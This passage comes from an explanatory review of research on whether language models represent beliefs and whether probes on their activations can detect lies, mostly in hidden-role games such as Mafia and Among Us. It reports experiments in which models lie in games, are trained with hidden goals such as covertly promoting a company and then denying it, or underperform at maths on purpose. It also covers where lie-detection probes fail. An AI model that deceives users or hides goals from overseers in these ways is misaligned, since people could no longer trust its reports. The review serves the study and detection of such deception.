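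In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check called a *control task*. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well as the first probe, the first probe's accuracy is poor evidence about the model.

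In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested belief probes on models of different sizes, using control tasks. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on models further trained to follow instructions or chat. The researchers concluded that this was not merely because larger models give a probe more numbers. But the probes' accuracy could fall when a prompt changed in ways that didn't alter its meaning. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), found that even changes that should have helped could affect the results.

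What a fall in accuracy means depends on the test. If a researcher trains a new probe for each wording and accuracy still falls, the information has become harder to find. If they reuse the old probe, the information may be just as clear but in a different direction. Either way, a probe trained on one style of prompt may fail on a Mafia transcript.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes a case where this test and a probe gave very different results. The models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the activations at the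 colour words perfectly distinguished the colour Anna believed from the real one, while a probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

The researchers then looked for the part of those activations that determines which colour the model answers. When they replaced it with the same part from another text, the model answered with that text's colour. If this part marked blue as Anna's belief, a replacement designed to change answers about Anna should not have changed answers about reality, but it changed them 87% to 95% as strongly as answers about Anna. The perfect probe had found a real difference between the two colour words, perhaps only a trace of the words before them, but this part of the activations did not determine whether the model reported Anna's belief or the real colour.

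That choice depended on activations at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues copied a small part of them from a text about a different object and colour. The model then switched between Anna's colour and the real one every time, and never answered with the colour from the other text. When they removed this part from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The part found for "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

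### Tracing an answer step by step

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole process a model uses to answer questions about beliefs. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct and found the same process in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

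The researchers propose that the model does this in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. It stores copies of the character's and container's marks with the drink. The activations at the word "coffee" then contain "second character" and "second container" as well as "second drink".
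3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads find the drink with matching marks and bring back its own mark, "second drink".
4. Attention heads in later layers use that mark to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 *lookbacks*. Each works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays with the coat and the owner later uses the other half to collect it.

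To test this account, the researchers gave the model pairs of stories and copied activations from its run on one story into its run on the other. In one experiment, the second story put Carla and her cup first and used new drinks, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token into the run on the original story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The four steps predict this result, because at that stage the activations contain only the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

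Two other experiments tested the earlier steps. In the first, the researchers took two versions of a story that told the same events in opposite orders and swapped the activations at the drink tokens. Swapping them between layers 33 and 38 changed the model's answer to the other drink. In the second, they swapped the marks on the characters and containers. This changed the answer only when they also held the activations at the drink tokens fixed, because otherwise both halves of the ticket changed together and still matched.

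Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other. If Bob could not see Carla, the correct answer to a question about what he believed was in her cup was "unknown". The researchers took the activations for the sentence about what Bob could see from a story in which he could see Carla, and copied them into a story in which he could not. Between layers 10 and 23, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations for the question and answer instead changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets of activations were copied, as expected if the model has to match two copies of a mark.

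These experiments are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers predicted particular wrong answers and the model gave them. But the stories are very simple, with fewer characters than a game of Mafia and no lying. In the basic version, nobody has a false belief, and the same four steps would answer the question "What did Carla pour into the cup?" The prompt also stated that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models could reliably answer questions that depended on who could see whom.

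### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The lookback experiments don't show whether the process is specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigated this by comparing belief stories with similar texts that involve no minds.

In one belief story, Alice sees a food truck on one street, and its owner moves it to another after she has gone. In the matching text, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to answer where the photograph shows it. A third set of texts consists of short Python programs. The line "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, so b keeps the old contents when the original changes, while "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so b changes too. In each case, the answer depends on whether Alice, the photograph or the variable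 b still has the old information.

Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, influenced whether the model gave the old answer or the current one. A mostly different group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer itself. The heads that separated old from current information were largely the same in all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the sizes of their effects correlated at 0.90 between the belief and Python tasks and at 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks.

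The researchers then pushed 22 of the earlier heads in directions calculated from each kind of text. On belief questions, the direction from photographs moved the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 from belief stories, while the direction from Python moved it by 15.6. The belief direction transferred less well to Python, where it had only 36% of the effect of Python's own direction.

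A probe trained to distinguish false beliefs from true ones may therefore detect outdated information of any kind. In people, by contrast, a brain area called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues accept that their experiments may have missed processes specific to beliefs in models. People could also use general abilities to understand others, so a shared process does not rule out theory of mind. Researchers should still test a probe on false photographs before calling it a belief probe.

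### When does an internal state count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief:

- Accuracy: the state usually matches the facts that the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: the model's beliefs fit together. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to one.
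- Uniformity: the model represents beliefs in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the state affects what the model does.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. For instance, many internal patterns can be roughly coherent without being beliefs.

The criteria are about a model's own beliefs, but they can be adapted to its picture of other minds. Accuracy then means matching what Noor believes, whether or not she is right. The probes on Mistral were only moderately accurate by this standard. Mistral's combined direction did better on the criterion of use, because adding it changed the model's answers.

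The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Zhu and colleagues' direction carried over to a second benchmark, but Prakash and colleagues found that Llama stored the same kind of mark in different parts of its activations for two sets of stories. Uniformity matters most for hidden-role games, where the correct labels are usually unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can use a uniform representation to discover beliefs in new domains. A researcher could then train a probe on simple stories, where the labels are known, and apply it to a game.

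### Choosing labels in a hidden-role game

A researcher can label every example of Noor's story with what is true and what she believes, because the text states or implies both. The researcher has no such label for what Ben believes about Ann in his game. The players' true roles or Ben's own reports could serve as labels instead, but neither is the same as his belief.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the activations of the model playing Ben, and uses the true roles to label statements such as "Ann is Mafia". The probe will learn to find evidence of guilt, whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion from it. Ibraheem and colleagues' classifiers could partly identify Mafia members from the chat alone, and the model's activations contain information about the same chat, so the probe might detect the Mafia better than Ben does.

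A probe that measured Ben's beliefs perfectly would also look inaccurate whenever he was wrong, if it were scored against the true roles. In one batch of MafiaScope games, only 61% of the village side's confident guesses about roles were correct, so a perfect readout of those guesses would match the true roles 61% of the time. A probe that matched the true roles 80% of the time would have to be measuring something other than those guesses. To see how much the chat alone reveals about the roles, the researcher could train a simple classifier on the chat's words and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

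True roles are better labels for Ann, because her instructions name her partner. But a probe might detect only that Dina's name appeared in those instructions.

The alternative is to use belief reports as labels. If some reports are wrong at random, a large training set can average out the errors, but consistent errors remain. If the model playing Ann always lies that Dina is a villager, a probe trained on its reports will learn to predict "villager" and will seem to confirm the lie. Likewise, if players overestimate how many others suspect them, the probe's predictions will also be too high.

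Second-order beliefs are the hardest to label because the true roles do not determine what Ann thinks Ben believes. A researcher could train a probe on Ann's activations with Ben's reported beliefs as labels, but the probe would then learn to detect evidence of what Ben believes, whether or not the model playing Ann had used that evidence.

Researchers also have to decide how to label the absence of a belief. In the opening round of one set of MafiaScope games, villagers and Doctors answered "Unknown" to 75% of questions about roles. A probe for "Ben thinks Ann is Mafia" will learn different things depending on whether those answers count as "no", form a third category or are left out. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, study a similar problem with facts. They train a linear probe to separate true statements from all others,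 then measure how far its boundary moves when the definition of truth changes. Researchers could do the same with different definitions of suspicion.

A researcher could get better labels by creating the beliefs. They could save a game and make two copies of Ben's conversation, one where the Sheriff privately tells him that Dina is Mafia and one where the Sheriff tells him she is a villager. If Ben has good reason to trust the Sheriff, the labels are fairly reliable, and because the public conversation is identical, the probe cannot rely on how Dina talks. The researcher would then test the probe in games where nobody tells Ben Dina's role and he has to infer it.

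Steele and colleagues' results give some reason to think such a probe could transfer. They compared beliefs that a text states outright with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. In models without chat training, the part of the activations that controlled answers about one kind also controlled answers about the other, with 74% to 97% of the effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the part found for stated beliefs had only 47% of the effect on answers about inferred ones. The beliefs tested were a character's beliefs about the colour of a cup, and a player's suspicions may work differently.

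The researcher would still need to alter the activations during a game. If pushing them towards "Dina is Mafia" makes Ben more likely to name Dina when asked privately, and a random push of the same size does not, the activations the probe reads affect his answers. The researcher could also push towards "Dina is a doctor" or "Dina is tired". If those also made Ben name her as Mafia, the Mafia push might only be drawing attention to her name.

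## Can activations show that a speaker is lying?

A probe for Ben's suspicions is hard to train because nobody knows the correct labels. Ann's lies look easier to label. Her instructions list the Mafia members, so a researcher can label her accusation of Carl as a lie. A probe trained on many such examples might detect lies when nobody knows what the speaker believes, including lies in answer to private questions.

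### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

If Ann lies to Ben by telling him that Carl is Mafia, and Ben believes her and repeats the accusation, Ben is mistaken but not lying, even though he says the same words she did.

Ann can also mislead people without saying anything false. If Fay accused her only after Ann had accused Carl, Ann can truthfully point this out to get the others to conclude that Fay was protecting a partner.

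Researchers make these distinctions differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, which excludes both Ben's mistake and Ann's remark about Fay. Their definition can include a true statement if the speaker believes it is false. For example, a villager who thinks Carl is innocent but calls him Mafia to fit in has told a knowing falsehood, even if Carl turns out to be Mafia.

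Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something incorrect, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead. But they used GPT-4o-mini to label the lies in their experiment and prompted it to consider only factual correctness, so a mistake like Ben's would count as a lie.

### A lie detector for Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, whose study of Among Us produced the deception ratings discussed earlier, also trained linear probes on activations from layer 20 of the 40-layer model Phi-4 and tested them on records of 400 games. Most of the training data had nothing to do with the game. One set, for example, paired factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest.

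They measured success by *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

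A probe trained on contrasting honest and dishonest prompts had an AUC of 0.94 for lies in the game and 0.99 for deception. These scores are high for a probe that wasn't trained on the game, but it may be detecting something other than lying.

### The lie or the role?

Impostors do nearly all the lying in these games, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their deception label is "very correlated" with the Impostor role. GPT-4o-mini was also given each player's role before it labelled their actions, which may have strengthened the correlation. The role is easy to detect from activations because an Impostor's prompt begins by naming it, and the activations at any later word can contain information from the prompt.

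Suppose that crewmates make 100 statements, all true, and Impostors make 40, of which 27 are lies. A probe that recognises the role but cannot detect lies will give all 40 Impostor statements the same high score. Each lie then outranks the 100 crewmate statements and ties with the Impostors' 13 true ones, so the AUC for lies is

(100 + 13/2) / 113 = 0.94.

That equals the published figure. If the deception label nearly coincides with the role, the same probe's AUC for deception will be close to 1. A probe that detects only the role could therefore achieve about the same scores as those published.

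The training data makes this explanation more likely, since an instruction to pretend to be dishonest resembles an instruction to play an Impostor. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. When the model wrote its own responses in a game, the probes did not consistently score its lies higher than its honest statements. When the researchers inserted responses that made no claim about the fact in question, and so could not be lies about it, the probes' scores still revealed which instruction the model had received.

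Comparing lies with true statements made in the same role would settle whether a probe detects lying or only the role. If it detects lying, an Impostor's lies should score higher than an Impostor's true statements, and likewise for crewmates. A probe that detects only the role would have an AUC of 0.5 in both tests. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) takes a similar approach to Avalon, trying to identify deceptive messages rather than deceptive roles because players on both sides may lie.

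Hollinsworth and colleagues collected Among Us statements that are suitable for this comparison. A language model judged each statement against what the player knew, and the researchers excluded statements that it considered misleading but not false. They kept equal numbers from each role:

| Role | True statements | Knowing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmate | 1,616, all unprompted | 1,616, all produced by an added instruction to lie |
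| Impostor | 1,616, of which 313 unprompted | 1,616, all unprompted |

Knowing a speaker's role doesn't help predict lies in this collection. But the Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to instruct them to lie. A probe might therefore separate the Crewmates' lies from their truths by detecting traces of that instruction. The fairest test would compare the Impostors' 1,616 unprompted lies with their 313 unprompted truths. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on the statements and tested them mainly on other tasks.

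This data also doesn't clearly separate true but misleading statements from other true statements. In one published example of a true statement, an Impostor who has just killed someone suggests discussing who was in which room. It writes in its reasoning that it plans to make a misleading statement to deflect attention.

### One denial, two speakers

The Among Us statements are part of FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement the speaker knows is false. In almost all of these, the evidence that the statement is false is in the transcript or is common knowledge. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer to a factual question and, when asked if the answer was accurate, says yes. A probe could learn to detect such contradictions, which any careful reader could find.

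A probe can detect lies from the activations of a model that is only reading them. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts written by Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash, and a probe on GLM's activations detected Gemini's falsehoods with an AUC of 0.979. GLM had no access to what Gemini believed, so the probe must have relied on evidence in the text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which the text didn't help distinguish lies from honest statements. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to steer some customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. A second version, trained to pursue a different goal, truthfully denied promoting Bird Labs. The researchers removed both models' written reasoning, which left transcripts with the same structure. A probe trained on FIBS separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of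 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The two models are different networks, so their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to lying. A further test with the Bird Labs model alone makes this explanation less likely. The model promotes the company only when its prompt describes the user as an "enterprise" customer. For "free" users, it behaves like the original model, so its denial is true. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it would flag at most 2% of the model's honest denials to enterprise customers:

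- When an enterprise customer asked about promoting Bird Labs, the probe flagged 94% of the denials, all of which were lies.
- When an enterprise customer asked about goals the model did not have, it flagged at most 2%.
- When a free user asked about promoting Bird Labs, it flagged 2%.

The enterprise setting is comparable to the Impostor role. Neither honest denials in that setting nor the subject of Bird Labs alone triggered the probe. It was triggered only when the enterprise setting and the subject of Bird Labs were combined, as one would expect from a lie detector.

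The same pattern could arise if the probe detected that the model had a relevant secret, whether or not the model was lying about it. The model almost always reveals its goal when an enterprise customer gives a certain password, so researchers could test this explanation by running the probe on those confessions, which a lie detector should not flag.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when the model tells free users it has no hidden goal, the character it has adopted "believes" this. In a game of Mafia, a model might likewise play an innocent Ann so completely that its activations show no sign of lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) looks for a signal that distinguishes questions a model can answer from questions nobody can answer, and measures it while the model denies knowing something. If Ann says she has no idea who the Mafia are, such a signal might still show that she does know.

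### Weaker results and earlier failures

The probe did best on Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested it on seven other models with hidden goals, taken from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.94 for four of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths in English.

A probe with a high AUC can also miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. With a limit of 2% false alarms, the probe caught only 40% of the lies from the median model. AgentDecept's probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 57% of the transcripts containing falsehoods when it could flag 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when it could flag only 1%. Even at these limits, most flagged statements could be honest in a long game with few lies.

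Activations may not be necessary for detecting lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", a method similar to the token-probability readout in AmongUs-X. This method had a median AUC of 0.91, the same as the probe, and caught 39% of the lies at the same limit on false alarms.

Earlier probes had failed in this setting. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 50%. An established probe scored 85% on models prompted to lie, but only 52% on models trained to have hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues' new probe scored 65% on the hidden-goal models. Both probes had an AUC of 0.75 on those models, so the older one tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold for flagging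 a lie was in the wrong place.

In a roughly comparable test, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a median AUC of 0.94. They attribute much of the improvement to the probe's design, a small neural network that uses activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange. Simple linear probes trained on the same data had median AUCs of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers.

Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all these tests. To label a statement as a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believes something else, and finding that evidence is already a form of lie detection. Both teams kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so their results provide little evidence about lies that the reasoning does not reveal.

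The maths model shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when it denied having it. They note that the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included, before the denial, an example of the model answering a maths question badly. But the example also put evidence of the lie into the text, and the probe was trained to detect lies from evidence in the text.

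### Features labelled "deception"

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. If a feature meant "I am lying", researchers could use it to detect lies without training a probe.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested how well ten features related to honesty or deception separated Impostors from crewmates in their Among Us games. One labelled "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" had an AUC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception had 0.851. Four had an AUC of exactly 0.5, and one for contexts involving deception had 0.182, so it was usually more active for crewmates. Because the AUCs measure how well the features distinguish the two roles, they are even weaker evidence about lying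 than the probe's results. Artificially strengthening the best features did not make Impostors honest. Small changes had no clear effect, and large ones made the model incoherent.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked at features during a specific lie. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, writing a transcript of the first rounds and casting a model as the secret Fascist leader. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. They ran 2 to 30 trials with each of 38 models, and every model lied at least once.

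In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the lies, and only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 deception-related features, but the model kept lying about which side it was on. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

These preliminary results are evidence against relying on feature labels, but not against probes. A feature labelled from texts about deception may respond when the model reads about a lie but not when it tells one. A probe can also combine many unlabelled features.

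DeLeeuw and colleagues found some support for using unlabelled features in a different scenario, where a model could make an illegal trade. The overall pattern of features separated responses that made the trade from refusals. However, the most informative features they list concern things like trade execution code and quantity fields, so they may distinguish trading from refusing to trade rather than lies from honest statements.

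### One kind of lie or many?

A probe that detects lies rather than roles may still detect only some kinds of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. On one part of MASK, it scored only 0.374, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The team also trained several probes, each with prompts about a particular kind of deception. Choosing the best of these for each set raised the average AUC to 0.797.

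That figure overstates how well the probes would work in practice, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test results. But probes trained on examples from the same set as the test had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differed between deceptive and honest responses, but in ways that a general probe did not detect.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told when instructed to with lies it told because the situation gave it an incentive. The activation directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had an alignment of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. Probes trained on instructed lies could still separate spontaneous deception from honesty with 89% balanced accuracy. But when the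 probes were also used to classify the kind of deception, they correctly identified only 16% of the made-up claims and 39% of the omissions.

Luikham also found that pushing the activations away from a deceptive direction usually stopped the model from lying in cases where it had made something up. This worked in 97% of cases with the direction from instructed lies and 86% with the one from spontaneous lies, compared with 35% with random directions. There were few such cases, but the results suggest that these directions influence lying in a way the labelled features did not.

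There is also evidence for a more general signal. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that transferred between families of models and between different ways of prompting a lie. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. The probe therefore probably did not rely on particular words, but it could have detected a common response to being asked to deceive, which might also be the same in every language.

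Mafia falls between the two cases Luikham compared. Ann's role gives her a reason to deceive, but nobody tells her which lie to tell. A probe would need to be tested on lies of this kind, with true statements from the same player for comparison.

### What Ann thinks of Emil

If a reliable probe flags Ann's accusation of Carl, it shows that she does not believe he is Mafia, but not why she chose him or whether she expected Emil to believe her. She could know from her instructions that Carl is not Mafia, without any theory of mind. A model that always accuses the first villager on the list lies just as knowingly as one that chooses Carl because it has noticed that Emil distrusts him.

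A low probe score is even less informative than a high one. If Ben says that Carl is Mafia and the score is low, Ben may believe it, or he may have no opinion and be repeating what he heard.

Researchers might be able to use a lie-detection probe to investigate second-order beliefs. In a copy of Ann's conversation, they could write "Emil suspects me" as her private answer, then replace it with "Emil does not suspect me" and compare the probe's scores. If the second answer looked much more like a lie, that would be evidence that Ann thinks Emil suspects her. Hollinsworth and colleagues already make a similar comparison between "Yes" and "No" answers to a question about whether the model's own response was truthful. Researchers would first have to test the method in games where Ann is told what Emil thinks, and then in games where she has to work it out.

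## Do models act on the beliefs they hold?

When Ben casts the last vote in the example game, a vote for Carl eliminates Carl, and a vote for Ann leaves chance to decide between the two. Suppose Ben values removing a Mafia member at 1 point, and feels that opposing the larger group costs him k points because it could make him the next suspect. If he thinks Ann is Mafia with probability a and Carl with probability c, then a vote for Carl is worth c, and a vote for Ann is worth

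(a + c)/2 − k.

He will therefore vote for Carl whenever a − c is less than 2k. If he does not mind standing out, k is zero, and his vote shows that he suspects Carl at least as much as Ann. If k is 0.3, he will vote for Carl even if he thinks Ann is 70% likely to be Mafia and Carl only 20%. A researcher who sees only the vote cannot work out both what Ben believes and what he wants.

Economists have the same problem when they study choices under uncertainty. Charles Manski argued in "Measuring Expectations" (2004) that the same choices can fit many combinations of expectations and preferences, so economists have had to make assumptions about one to infer the other. He recommended asking people for their expectations directly, as probabilities.

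Measuring a player's belief separately from its vote also lets a researcher check whether the player acts on that belief. The *belief–action gap* is the difference between the action that would best serve a model's goals, given its measured beliefs, and the action it takes. Measuring this gap requires knowing the player's goals, which are hard to determine in Mafia, so much of the research uses simpler games with stated payoffs.

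### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt well to their behaviour. Psychologists usually test people only on the first because they assume that someone who can predict another person will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume this about language models.

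They measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the reward a player misses by not responding in the best possible way:

regret = sum over rounds of (reward from the best response − reward earned).

In the main experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays Rock, the best response is always Paper, which earns 1 point per round. A model that plays all three moves equally often averages 0, so its regret, the shortfall from the best response, is 1 point per round.

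The researchers also asked each model to predict its partner's next move, then calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
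| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played Rock, Paper, Scissors about as well as someone choosing at random. Choosing each move a third of the time is the equilibrium strategy and protects against an opponent who would exploit any pattern, but it works poorly against someone who has chosen Rock fifty times in a row.

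The predictions are weak evidence of theory of mind, because a language model's basic skill is continuing text, and the obvious continuation of a long list of Rocks is another Rock. The poor play may have little to do with theory of mind either. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do, its regret was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple program. It had nothing left to predict, so it must have failed to choose the winning move. Riemer and colleagues suspect that it struggled to reason over the long record of the game. In a version that emphasised winning and left out the payoff table, regret fell to 0.10.

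The DeepSeek model did the opposite of Llama 2, playing better than its own predictions would have allowed. Its moves therefore reflected a more accurate picture of the partner than its answers to the private question did. But it did not play well against partners that reacted to its moves, where its regret was 0.91.

### A can of mouldy Pringles

A model can also fail to use a belief when it is predicting someone else's behaviour. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask three questions about each story:

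- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The second answer depends on the first, and the third depends on both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 21 models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
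| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models can infer mental states but often fail to apply them. The 50% they give for random answers is a poor baseline for the first column, because the main character is unaware of the problem in every story. The right answer to the first question is therefore always "no", and a model that said "no" to everything would score 100%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 92% on awareness but only 22% on behaviour, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62% on awareness. On the third question, the right answer is always that the behaviour is reasonable, so a model inclined to disapprove of buying mouldy food will score far below 50%.

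A follow-up test gives better evidence that the models could draw the right conclusion. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking about behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 50% to 83%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score only to 63%. In one published example, it reasoned at length about a venomous snake in a toolbox without considering that the neighbour did not know it was there. The reminder may have helped partly by hinting that awareness mattered.

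GPT-5, the newest model in the test, came out in August 2025, and most of the others are from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do much better.

### Comparing beliefs with payoffs

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured beliefs and actions together in three games. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B. The model is given the payoffs and the history of play, but not the fixed probability with which its opponent chooses A.

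Suppose the model earns 2 points for playing A if the opponent also plays A, and 8 if the opponent plays B. For playing B, it earns 6 and 4 points respectively. If the model believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time, its expected score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points for A and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 for B. Given that belief, the model should play B, because A would earn 1.6 points less on average.

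The second game is a form of poker in which each of three players holds one card from a deck of 20. The third is Chameleon, in which four players give one-word clues. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They measured each belief by asking the model a private question and by training a linear probe to predict the true answer from activations at the last token before the model acted.

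They call the probe's output an "internal belief", meaning the most accurate estimate a linear readout can recover, whether or not the model uses it. This is looser than the everyday sense of belief.

#### From observations to beliefs

The first gap Sobotka and colleagues describe is the *observation–belief gap*, the difference between a model's beliefs and the truth. The probe was more accurate than the private answers in four of five tasks, including identifying the Chameleon. The exception was guessing the secret word in Chameleon, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

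Both kinds of belief became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps. In one version of the two-choice game, the opponent is one of two types, and the prompt describes each type's habits. Probes of the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when each type had a single habit, but less than 65% of the time when each type's habits differed between "red" and "blue" rounds.

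The models' beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. Suppose one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Llama's decoded beliefs changed by close to the correct amount in the early rounds, but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

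#### From beliefs to actions

To measure the belief–action gap, the researchers generated 1,000 two-choice games with random payoffs. They calculated what each model's choices would earn on average and what the model would earn if it always chose the best response to its decoded belief.

Llama scored only 34% of the way from random to perfect play. If every game had equal stakes, this would mean choosing the better action about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Acting on the beliefs the probe decoded would have recovered 96% of the points it lost. Llama's answers to private questions showed the same pattern, so the gap between its beliefs and its actions does not depend on treating the probe's output as a belief.

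Sobotka and colleagues also report that each of the three models would have earned more in about 95% of games by following its decoded beliefs. This figure makes the gap between belief and action look larger than it is, because the researchers compared the best response with the model's full set of action probabilities. A model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still count as able to earn more. The 95% mainly reflects how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action, so the points lost are a better measure of the gap.

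Some of those losses have nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In half of all two-choice games with independent, random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers' sample prompt describes such a game, in which B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and A only 4.2 or 4.4. A model that plays A in this game has failed to compare payoffs. Models also favoured certain letters. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was. The preference for A remained even when the prompt listed B first.

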